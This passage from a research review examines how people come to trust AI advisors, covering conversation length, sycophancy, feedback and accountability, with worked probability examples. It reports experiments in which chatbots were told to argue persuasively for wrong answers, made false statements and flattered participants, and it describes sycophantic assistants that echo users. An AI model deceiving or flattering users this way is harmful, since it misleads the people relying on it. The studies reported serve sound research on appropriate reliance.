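Laban and colleagues also tested whether repeating the facts would help. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four kinds of task.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction at once | 87 | 93 |
| All pieces listed in one fresh message | 84 | 91 |
| One piece per turn | 50 | 59 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 62 | 65 |
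| One piece per turn, with all pieces restated at the end | 67 | 77 |

GPT-4o had all the facts both when it scored 91 and when it scored 77. The main difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong attempts. A person who has spent several rounds clarifying a case may therefore gain more from a new conversation than from another turn in the old one. According to The Decoder, the researchers recommend asking the model to summarise all the requests so far and starting a new chat with that summary. Someone accountable for the decision should read the summary first, because it could carry an old mistake into the new conversation.

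Deleting the AI's side of a conversation can make its final answer better or worse. Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged", and had it produce the final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 303 of 595 failures but caused 195 of 1,329 successes to fail. The average score across all tasks rose by less than three points. Scores rose by 22 points on calls to other software but fell by 13 points on programming, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are worth keeping.

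The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, changing a single reply improved the final score. The reply's distance from the end made almost no difference, so a person can't find the damaging reply just by looking at the latest ones. Some of these improvements were probably luck, because the researchers had picked conversations that had already failed. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result every time.

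Developers can also address the problem in training. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for answering correctly and for withholding an answer when it lacks the facts. The method raised performance on these tasks from 62.6% to 75.1%.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the loss comes from a breakdown in communication between user and model rather than a lack of capability. They reduced the loss considerably by adding a second program that uses past interactions to rewrite the user's vague messages as explicit instructions before the model sees them. The high scores for a single fresh message support their explanation. But the program can misinterpret what the internist meant, and she would need to see the rewritten message to notice.

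These results suggest that a physician should give the chatbot the whole case at the start. Siden and colleagues found no advantage in doing so, but their study spread 22 physicians over four styles, so it could easily have missed an advantage.

### Persuasion and flattery

Further rounds also give an advisor more chances to change someone's mind, whether or not it is right. In Michael and colleagues' consultancy sessions, about a quarter of the judges who questioned a human expert still chose the wrong answer. A defence of a wrong answer can contain real quotations and sensible replies to objections, so asking for more of either doesn't necessarily reveal the error.

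When an assistant flatters the user, influence runs in the opposite direction, from the person to the AI. Researchers call such an assistant sycophantic. It tends to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, so its advice repeats her own opinion in better prose.

Suppose the worker in the hotel example, who is 70% sure that a review is fake, types her verdict before asking the advisor. Half of the time the advisor repeats her verdict regardless of the truth, and otherwise it gives its usual answer, which is right 80% of the time. Its agreement should raise her confidence to 78%, compared with 90% if the advisor were independent. If she always follows the advice, she is right 75% of the time instead of 80%.

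If a person doesn't know that her advisor flatters her, the error in her confidence grows with each round. Suppose the advisor agrees three times, and that its answers are independent apart from the flattery. She will believe she is 99% likely to be right when only 89% is justified. Flattery never produces disagreement, so a person who suspects it should give her advisor's agreement less weight but take its objections as seriously as before.

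The internist could also avoid giving the AI an opinion to repeat by writing "lymphoma" on paper and sending only the findings. This also has a drawback, since the AI can't point out flaws in reasoning it hasn't been given.

Another defence against a persuasive wrong answer is to check the steps behind it. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people who judged whether claims were true. One claim described the purpose of a trade treaty and said that all World Trade Organization members were parties to it. The AI split this claim into three smaller facts. Some participants worked through the smaller facts one by one, with the documents the AI had used for each, before judging the whole claim. Others judged the whole claim in one step. Participants followed fixed steps rather than talking freely with the AI, but the steps resemble what a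 careful person does when she questions a chatbot about its reasons.

Working through the steps did not improve people's overall accuracy or how well they relied on the AI overall, but it did help when the AI's advice was misleading. People who checked the steps relied on the AI less and became less confident after seeing its advice, which protects them from bad answers but can also lead them to reject good ones. He et al. then asked participants to reflect on how useful each document was, hoping they would check more carefully. Performance got worse, probably because the extra work overloaded participants.

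## How people learn how far to trust the advisor

To judge how far to trust an AI advisor, a person needs a record of how often it has been right, because checking the steps behind one answer reveals little about the next. Trust calibration is how closely her estimate of the advisor's reliability matches its actual reliability. It improves when she sees how earlier advice turned out, updates her estimate, and relies on the next answer accordingly, but any of these steps can fail.

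### What a record can teach

Someone who starts with high trust in an advisor learns more from its failures than from its successes. Suppose the worker judging hotel reviews believes her advisor is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if she had checked ten of its answers and found eight correct. She then learns the truth about four more reviews. Her estimate rises to 86% (12 out of 14) if the advisor was right about all four, and falls to 57% (8 out of 14) if it was wrong about all four.

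The firmer her starting belief, the more slowly she should change it. Here, she should think the advisor worse than a coin toss only after seven errors in a row. If her starting estimate of 80% had only the weight of two checked answers, four errors in a row would lower it to 27%.

Small differences in reliability take much longer to detect. For the hotel worker, the advisor is worth asking at 80% reliability but not at 70%. She would have to learn the truth about more than 100 reviews, on average, before the evidence favoured one figure over the other by 20 to 1.

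Outside experiments, people may rarely find out whether an AI's advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that outcomes can come late, as with financial or career advice, or never. They can also depend on much besides the advice, as when a job application fails. And because people mostly ask an AI about things they don't know, they are badly placed to notice its errors themselves.

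A person who doesn't see outcomes may judge the advisor by how often it agrees with her. The hotel worker's independent advisor will agree with her on 62% of reviews, so a flattering advisor that always repeats her verdict will look better to her.

People can sometimes judge an advisor by indirect signs. Jones and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people told good human advisors from bad ones without feedback. In one, the advisors estimated the dates of historical events, so an absurd estimate, such as 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution, would show that an advisor knew little. A yes-or-no answer can't be absurd in this way, and a chatbot can make a bad answer sound reasonable by explaining it.

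### Four experiments with and without feedback

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to see whether people learn from repeated conversations how reliable a chatbot is. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again.

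In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant's first answer twice and disagreed twice. On the fifth question it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

The AI was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. It was instructed to argue for the assigned answer as persuasively as possible and was allowed to give false information. Participants knew only that "the advisor" might not always be correct. Those who received feedback saw the right answer after each conversation.

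The fifth question differed between experiments. In the first two, it was one the participant had been very unsure about. In the third, it was the one she had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI was always arguing for a wrong answer. The third experiment also gave some participants only a hint that named an answer without reasons. The fourth experiment drew the fifth question from participants' most confident answers, right or wrong, and had some participants talk to another participant instead of an AI.

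The table gives the share of participants who adopted the advisor's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment and condition | Advisor right in all four earlier conversations | Right in half | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, unsure participants, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, unsure participants, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, confident participants, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
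| 3: AI, confident participants, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: bare hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: bare hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI, confident participants, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human advisor, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

People who got feedback relied much more on an AI that had been right than on one that had been wrong, but the AI's record made no detectable difference to people who got no feedback. In the third experiment, the consistently wrong AI even persuaded slightly more people than the consistently right one (48% against 38%), though chance could easily explain the gap. These participants had started with the right answer and were, on average, 95% sure of it.

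The 61% in the first experiment is partly defensible, even though those participants had just watched the AI fail four times, because they were close to guessing on the fifth question. Their average confidence was 21% on a scale where zero means no idea, which on Jones and colleagues' reading implies about a 60% chance of being right. The hotel worker would still have rated her advisor at 57% after four errors, so a person with firm trust in AI had little reason to prefer her own answer. The 21% in the third experiment is a clearer failure, although it was not significantly above the rate at which people would have switched by chance.

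Feedback also made participants more likely to abandon correct answers. Of those who had seen the AI proved right four times, 67% then gave up a correct answer when it argued against them, compared with 38% of those who had met the same AI without feedback. Relative self-reliance (RSR), Schemmer and colleagues' measure, was thus 33% with feedback and 62% without. Participants given feedback had learned correctly that the advisor was usually right, but they couldn't tell from its record when it was wrong. The difference between the groups suggests that a confirmed record can also increase trust in AI, whereas Jones and colleagues conclude that such trust starts high and is lost rather than gained.

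People without feedback did notice some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the AI changed their minds 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a wrong one. Yet those who had resisted several false claims were no more sceptical on the fifth question. They seem to have judged each argument separately without concluding that the advisor was unreliable.

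Even people who reached that conclusion didn't always act on it. In the first experiment, participants rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong AI's advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just followed it. They also couldn't tell whether it was making honest mistakes or misleading them on purpose. An internist would want to know which, because carefully checking one diagnosis may be enough to guard against a mistake, but an advisor with another goal could mislead her about any diagnosis.

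The fourth experiment is the basis for the claim that people trust AI more than other people. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the advisor's answer 83% of the time when it was an AI and 65% of the time when it was a person. But the human advisors were other participants defending an assigned answer, which contradicted their own about half the time. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and even when arguing for the truth they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The comparison shows that GPT-5 argues better than an unprepared stranger, but not whether the internist would trust a chatbot over a cardiologist.

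### What persuaded people, and who resisted

Jones and colleagues checked GPT-5.5's labels against those of human readers, then had it label 3,563 conversations to find out which tactics worked. Flattery had the strongest link to success. When the AI's first message flattered participants, their odds of adopting its answer were about two and a half times as high, even after allowing for how they had opened the conversation. Appeals to authority were linked to failure. Misleading statements were linked to success, though the human readers often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

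These are correlations, since nobody assigned the AI to flatter some people and not others. Flattery also can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, yet GPT-5 changed people's minds in 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with them.

When the AI defended a wrong answer, it made at least one false statement in 94% of conversations. Participants had agreed not to look anything up, but a clinician with a textbook would usually have had a false statement to find. Longer conversations were no substitute for checking. The number of messages was not linked to persuasion in the third and fourth experiments, and in the second, longer conversations were only weakly linked to slightly less persuasion.

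People who said they enjoy effortful thinking resisted the AI better. Its success rate was about four percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in their score for this trait. Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability made no difference to how well people resisted, but only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the result may not apply to specialists.

The AI was less likely to win over people who started out right if they were confident. Jones and colleagues estimate that it would win over 82% of those who were 50% confident, but 60% of those who were 90% confident. Confidence made much less difference for people who started out wrong. However, confident participants were often wrong, including in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

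The participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, and those in the fourth were American adults recruited online. Everyone in the fourth received feedback, so the finding that people learn nothing without it comes only from students. No participants were paid more for right answers or held accountable for wrong ones. Each had only five conversations, all in one sitting, and those in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average. Four outcomes are enough to expose an advisor that is always wrong, but far too few to tell one that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70%. The students who received feedback therefore had an unusually easy lesson to learn. Months of use might teach people more, or give them more time to form habits.

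### Aversion and appreciation

Earlier researchers worried that people trusted algorithms too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people chose between human forecasts and a statistical model's. In the first, 361 participants played a business school's admissions officer and predicted how real students had ranked among their classmates. Some began with 15 practice cases, and after each one they saw the true result next to their own forecast, the model's or both. All participants then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more cases, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

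Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they still tended to avoid it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Confidence in their own forecasts was almost the same in both groups (2.70 and 2.60).

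An average of $1.78 means that the model came close enough in fewer than two cases out of ten. Even a good forecaster will miss most of the time on a task this hard, but participants seem to have blamed the model more than the task. The same reaction may hurt businesses. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors.

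Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported what looked like the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation*. They had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice in the algorithm group and 30% in the other group. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 with advice from the algorithm and 149 with advice from people.

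People also preferred algorithmic advice when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest, because Dietvorst and colleagues studied what happens after people see an algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in those studies who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. People seem to trust algorithms at first but lose that trust quickly when they see errors. Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment fits this pattern. An AI that had been wrong half the time persuaded far fewer people than one that had always been right (55% against 90%), while a human advisor's record made almost no difference.

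Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own judgement rather than someone else's. It also weakened with experience: expert forecasters relied less on the algorithm than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Accountable professionals meet both conditions, since they have expertise and a judgement of their own to defend.

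People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the task. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that consumers readily use algorithms for navigation but resist them for medical decisions and for tasks that seem subjective. Even in medicine, though, patients can prefer an AI when they know it performs better than a human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) found this in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* by reanalysing data that earlier researchers had taken as proof that patients always prefer a human. Patients preferred the human when the two had equally good records.

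Feedback can therefore improve calibration or damage it. It helped people recognize a bad advisor in Jones and colleagues' experiments, but put people off a good one in those of Dietvorst and colleagues. Dietvorst's participants saw the errors one by one, whereas Pezzo and Beckstead's patients knew how the two providers compared overall. An internist who remembers two of her chatbot's mistakes might judge it more fairly if she could see its overall error rate beside her own on the same kind of case. This idea is plausible, but no one has yet compared the two ways of presenting a record in a long-running conversation with a chatbot.

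### Confidence, warnings and questions

Designers have tried to help people calibrate their trust without waiting for outcomes. One method is to show the AI's confidence level with each answer. Suppose the hotel worker's advisor is right 95% of the time on half of the reviews and 65% on the rest, or 80% overall. If it marks which kind each review is, she can follow it on the first half and keep her own verdict, which is right 70% of the time, on the second. She will then be right 82.5% of the time, compared with 80% if she always followed the advisor. An AI can also show uncertainty with a prediction set, which lists several candidate answers instead of one.

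A decision-maker can rely on an advisor's stated confidence only if it is accurate, and to find that out she needs a record of how often its past answers were right. To tell whether answers given with "95%" confidence are right 95% of the time rather than 85%, she would need to check about 60 of them. The developer can do this testing far more easily, but the results are useful to her only if the test cases resemble her own.

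*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) cites experimental research showing that stating an AI's uncertainty in words can change how much people rely on it. This change improves calibration only if people rely less on the wrong answers than on the right ones. A chatbot that hedges everything would lower reliance on both.

A newer approach is to track a person's trust during the conversation and intervene when it seems too high or too low. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that keeps two running scores between 0 and 1. One estimates how trustworthy the system is, based on faults and corrections that a human observer enters. The other estimates how much the user trusts it, based mostly on whether she accepts its answers and partly on her ratings. If the scores differ too much, the chatbot displays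 a warning, and the observer can also have it correct or explain its answer.

Ding and colleagues tried the software with 15 people on tasks in hiring, finance and law. The warning for too much trust was a reminder to verify the output carefully. When it appeared on its own, the user's trust score stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases. When the observers planted faults, the score stayed the same in 16 of 25 cases. This was a trial run without a comparison group, so it can't show what caused any change, but it gives little reason to expect much from a standing reminder that the AI makes mistakes.

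Corrections narrowed the gap between the user's trust score and the system's own score in all six cases where the user's trust was too high. But entering a correction automatically raises the system's score, and the user's trust score rose in three of the six cases, so the gap closed mainly because the system's score went up. The system's starting score of 0.925 was also doubtful. It came from the underlying model's result on a general knowledge test, and it led the software to classify the user as too distrustful at the start of every session.

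Socratic questioning avoids the problem of how far to trust advice by giving none. In *Trust by Design*, Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (2026) describe a chatbot they built to help students reflect on difficult situations at university. It asks one open question at a time, based only on what the student has written, and does not recommend or interpret anything. Hassan and colleagues argue that such limits can produce appropriate reliance.

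Their pilot can't support this conclusion. Three students used the dialogue and one did not, and the study measured how much they liked the experience rather than whether they relied on the system appropriately. The system gave no advice for them to follow or reject. One student said the bot tells you that you are thinking correctly whether or not you are. The paper lists this remark as evidence that the bot does not flatter, but it reads more like a complaint about flattery.

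An advisor could still ask questions before giving its answer. Jones and colleagues' finding about people who enjoy effortful thinking makes it plausible that questions that prompt it would help others resist bad advice. But in He and colleagues' experiment, asking people to reflect on each document made their performance worse.

### When the outcome comes late or never

An accountable person often has to sign off on a decision long before she can know whether the advice was good. If the internist orders blood cultures, she will probably know within days whether the chatbot was right to suggest endocarditis. If the chatbot persuades her that cultures are unnecessary and she sends the patient home, he may recover or go to another hospital when he gets worse, and she may hear nothing in either case. She will then learn about the chatbot's false alarms more reliably than about the illnesses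 it missed, and could come to trust its reassurance too much.

Partial feedback also makes learning slow. She needs 100 or more outcomes to tell an advisor that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time. If she finds out what happened in one case out of ten, that will take 1,000 cases or more, and by then she may be using a different model. Jones and colleagues had to switch to GPT-5 for their fourth experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 had abandoned its position under pressure in 4.6% of the conversations in which it was defending a wrong answer, while GPT-5 never did so in its 702 conversations. A user who had learned that the AI gives way when it is wrong would have taken GPT-5's persistence as a sign that it was right.

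A hospital could shorten the wait by having its physicians consult the AI on old cases with confirmed diagnoses. It would show them the diagnosis straight after each case, and could repeat the exercise whenever the model changes. This is an inference from experiments with students and quiz questions, and nobody has shown that it works for clinicians. The old cases would have to be as difficult as current ones and include some where the AI's advice was wrong, or they would teach physicians to trust it too much.

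The patient also forms a view, usually from even less evidence. Kim and colleagues had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human advisor, who in some conditions worked with an AI assistant. Some advisors missed an invalid course. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, but those who saw the advisor make the mistake trusted the advisor less and were less willing to return. Participants did not trust the AI more when it caught the mistake. If patients react the same way, an internist whose chatbot corrects her in front of them will lose some of their confidence, even though it led her to the right diagnosis.

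## How accountability changes effort and reliance

A patient, department head, hospital review board or court may ask a doctor to explain a decision. This is process accountability if she has to justify how she reached the decision, and outcome accountability if they judge her by how it turned out. An internist who considered endocarditis, ordered the right tests and still missed the infection can satisfy a board that examines her reasoning but not one that looks only at results.

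It also matters when she learns that she will have to answer for her decision. If she knows before she sees the patient, she can read the notes more closely or ask the chatbot for its evidence. If the hospital first asks for an explanation after the patient has died, it is too late to improve that decision, and blaming her may not improve the next one either. Experiments with novice pilots on flight simulators, and an analysis of pilots' reports of real incidents, suggest that after a near miss, people who answer to supervisors think less about what they could have done differently, and so learn less.

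### How people prepare to explain themselves

Accountability makes the consequences of an error worse for the person, so by the rule for asking another round, it should make more checking worthwhile. It also makes her want a decision she can defend, and the one that is easiest to defend isn't always the one most likely to be right.

The psychological model tested in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) predicts how people respond to being accountable. If they know what their audience thinks and haven't yet taken a position, they move towards its view, because that takes the least effort. If they don't know its view, they think more flexibly and try to anticipate objections. If they have already taken a position, they put their effort into defending it.

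*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on accountability and judgement. According to the summary in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and didn't know their audience's views. Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017 that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For accountability to help, he said, people must respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

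AI advice makes these conditions harder to meet. A review board that can read the chat log knows what the AI recommended. If the internist expects the board to treat that recommendation as the obvious answer, she can adopt it without much thought. If she opened the conversation by typing "I think this is lymphoma", she has committed herself in writing and may use the later rounds to defend that diagnosis. None of the experiments described here tested either effect, but both follow from the model.

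Process accountability might lead her to look up the blood results herself, because she will have to cite them. It might also lead her to ask the chatbot two questions she doesn't need answered, so that she looks diligent in the log. Outcome accountability lets her skip pointless steps, but it may push her towards the action that would look least bad if it failed. Hall (2015) lists wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations among the harms researchers have linked to accountability.

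In real organisations, people's loyalties also affect how they respond to accountability. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from the account, research and creative departments of several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

### Judging the process or the result

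Many researchers have preferred process accountability because they believe people judged by results become anxious and think less carefully. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues tested this in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), over a much longer period than earlier laboratory studies. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a forecasting tournament to process accountability, outcome accountability, a mixture of both, or neither. Over ten months, participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015.

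Accountable forecasters were more accurate than those who weren't accountable. Those judged by results were more accurate than those judged on how well they followed guidelines for good forecasting (process accountability), and the gap grew over time. Both groups had received the same guidelines, so training can't explain the difference. Forecasters under process accountability, who had to explain their reasoning, wrote explanations that helped other forecasters more.

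Chang and colleagues had expected people under process accountability to fall back on standard practice, because people who follow it can claim they did all they could. An internist might similarly record that she consulted the approved AI system and followed its advice. That would protect her in a review even if the advice was poor.

Forecasters in the tournament also learned the answer to every question within months, which doesn't happen with many clinical decisions. A hospital needs many results to judge its doctors fairly by them. As with the hotel worker's advisors, it could take more than 100 cases to tell a better doctor from a worse one. A hospital that punishes doctors for single bad outcomes will mostly be punishing them for bad luck.

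In other experiments, judging people on their process improved their judgement when the outcome depended on adding up separate clues, but not when it depended on how the clues interacted. Explaining a decision step by step probably suits the first kind of problem better. It would help little with the two genetic markers unless the person already knew to consider them together.

### Whether accountable people check more

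The experiments on accountability and machines grew out of research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. This bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine that they could have checked.

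In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that measured effort and reliance without any accountability. Eighty students did a simulated flying task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed a button at points along a route. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

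The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 among students who had never had one. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

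These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when the aid was right 94% of the time. So a person can know that an advisor makes mistakes and still not check the gauge next to it. Better trust calibration would not have helped these students much, but a reason to check the gauge might have.

Two experiments with students suggest that accountability can supply that reason. Wilkins reports that students held accountable in a monitoring task by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among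 those who were accountable. The students were split across two levels of reliability and two of accountability, so each group had only about 13 people.

The evidence on professional pilots looks contradictory at first. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* on students and commercial pilots who flew simulated flights with automated aids. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) also reported results from two groups in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. Both abstracts present accountability as a remedy. But according to a later account of work with airline pilots, the accountability the experimenters imposed had no significant effect on performance.

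The wording of the abstracts resolves the conflict. Mosier and colleagues found more checking and fewer errors among participants who "perceived themselves as accountable", and Burdick and colleagues use almost the same words. Neither abstract reports that participants assigned to be accountable did better. The later account includes the same positive result for pilots who felt accountable, and adds that it came from an analysis done after the fact.

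This makes the pilot result a much weaker guide to policy. Conscientiousness may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, in which case telling a careless pilot that she is accountable will not change what she does. Airline pilots may also already feel so responsible for their passengers that an experimenter's instructions add little. Students in a laboratory don't have that responsibility for passengers, which could explain why accountability seemed to work on them.

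When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to "remember" expected signals that had not been there. Someone who must justify a decision can therefore honestly describe evidence she never saw. A hospital that wants to know how its doctors used a chatbot should check their explanations against the chat logs.

Telling people that they are responsible for a decision may not be enough to make them check an AI's advice. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people choose job applicants with the help of a dashboard that showed an AI's recommendations. Some participants received general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and some learned that they were responsible for the decision. Half of each group saw more heavily summarised data.

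Participants who were warned about possible errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly, but those who were told they were responsible did not. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. Unlike the statement about responsibility, the warning gave participants something to look for. The statement also differs from the accountability that Tetlock recommends, in which people expect to explain their decision to someone rather than just knowing that it is theirs.

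Wilkins had 40 people manage resources alongside an AI agent and told half of them that someone would interview them afterwards. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, the version published by León, Chiou and Wilkins, reports that accountability led people to share more. The two groups differed significantly on three of Wilkins's 11 measures, but not on how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Wilkins had also told the other half that he was not collecting data, so some of the difference may have arisen because they believed nothing they did mattered.

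People who do the task for a living may need less prompting to review an AI's recommendations. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them. In all four studies without automation bias, experts did tasks from their own work. Three of the nine also had experts do such tasks, and these found much weaker bias. The survey suggests that many participants in the earlier studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations. This is plausible, but the experts also knew more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of motivation.

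Checking also has to be easy enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. Accountability has to motivate people to make that effort each time, so removing a few clicks from the correction process might help as much as adding a review board.

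The aids in the flight and combat tasks could not hold a conversation. A student who wanted to check an instruction looked at a gauge, which was independent of the aid and always right. An accountable internist may instead put her extra effort into questioning the chatbot, whose answers come from the same source as the advice. Whether accountability improves her decision depends partly on whether it leads her to recheck the patient and the laboratory results.

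### When an error after overriding costs more

Suppose an AI recommends one of two options to the person accountable for a decision. If she follows the advice and it is wrong, she loses 1. If she overrides it and it was right, she loses 3, because everyone can see that she ignored good advice. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is right, given everything she knows.

- Following the advice costs her 1 × (1 − *p*) on average.
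- Overriding it costs her 3 × *p* on average.

Following the advice is better for her when 1 − *p* is less than 3*p*, which means when *p* is above 25%. If the two errors were equally bad for her, the threshold would be 50%. Between 25% and 50%, she does best for herself by following advice that is probably wrong.

Extra blame for overriding the advisor can lead even someone with good judgement to give up a verdict that is probably right. Suppose the worker judging hotel reviews is 90% sure that a review is fake, and the advisor, which is right 80% of the time, labels it genuine. Her verdict still has a 69% chance of being right. If she is blamed equally for a mistake whether or not she follows the advisor, she keeps her verdict. If she is blamed three times as much for a mistake made against the advice, her expected blame is 0.92 (3 × 0.31) for keeping her verdict and 0.69 for giving way,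 so she gives way.

| Cost of an error after overriding, compared with one after following | Follow if the advice has more than this chance of being right | How sure she must be beforehand to override an advisor that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| half | 67% | 67% |
| the same | 50% | 80% |
| 1.4 times | 42% | 85% |
| 3 times | 25% | 92% |
| 10 times | 9% | 98% |

When a decision-maker is blamed for overriding the AI, what Schemmer and colleagues call relative AI reliance rises and relative self-reliance falls, but she gets no better at telling right advice from wrong. An evaluation that measured only how often people accept the AI's corrections would show this as an improvement.

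McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, build the same idea into a general model. A person chooses between a safe and a risky action, such as ordering a test or doing without it. Being needlessly safe costs *c*₁, and taking a risk that goes wrong costs *c*₂. If she takes the risk against a recommendation to play it safe and it goes wrong, she suffers an extra loss, Δ. She then follows the safe recommendation whenever the chance of a bad outcome is above

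*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ).

With both ordinary costs at 1 and Δ at 2, this gives 1/4, the same 25% as before.

A doctor may set a low threshold for testing for the patient's sake rather than to protect herself. If missing endocarditis does ten times as much harm as a needless blood culture, an internist should order cultures whenever the chance of endocarditis is above 9%, even if nobody will blame her for a miss. If ignoring the AI's advice makes a miss three times as bad for her personally, her threshold falls to about 3%. The extra cultures she orders when the chance is between 3% and 9% protect her more than they help the patient.

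McLaughlin and Spiess offer two explanations for the extra loss. One is that going against a recommendation may trigger an audit or a backlash. The other is that people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and they may measure losses relative to the recommendation. If the second explanation is right, doctors could still be reluctant to override recommendations even if their hospital abolished every penalty for doing so.

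An example from their model shows how much accuracy is at stake. The person and the algorithm each see one number, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two add up to 1 or more. Both kinds of mistake do equal harm, and the algorithm recommends the safe option whenever its number is above one half.

The person and the algorithm are each wrong in 25% of cases when working alone. Together they are wrong in 12.5% if she is blamed equally for all errors, and in 15.6% if she is blamed three times as much for errors made against a recommendation. As that blame grows, she overrides the algorithm less often, until she always follows it. Her own number, which was the reason for involving her, then no longer affects the decision, and the error rate returns to 25%.

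One remedy is to have the algorithm make fewer recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess show that it should do so if people are afraid to overrule it, and that it can sometimes do better by making none. Another remedy, recommended by *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is to review agreements with the AI as well as disagreements. If a hospital reviews only disagreements, a doctor who overrides the AI faces a review even when she turns out to be right. Suppose the paperwork for each override is a fifth as bad for her as an ordinary error. Her threshold then falls from 25% to 20%.

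### Whether others punish overriding more

The threefold penalty is an assumption. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) offers a way to test it by measuring how much people would pay to punish someone who had followed or ignored advice.

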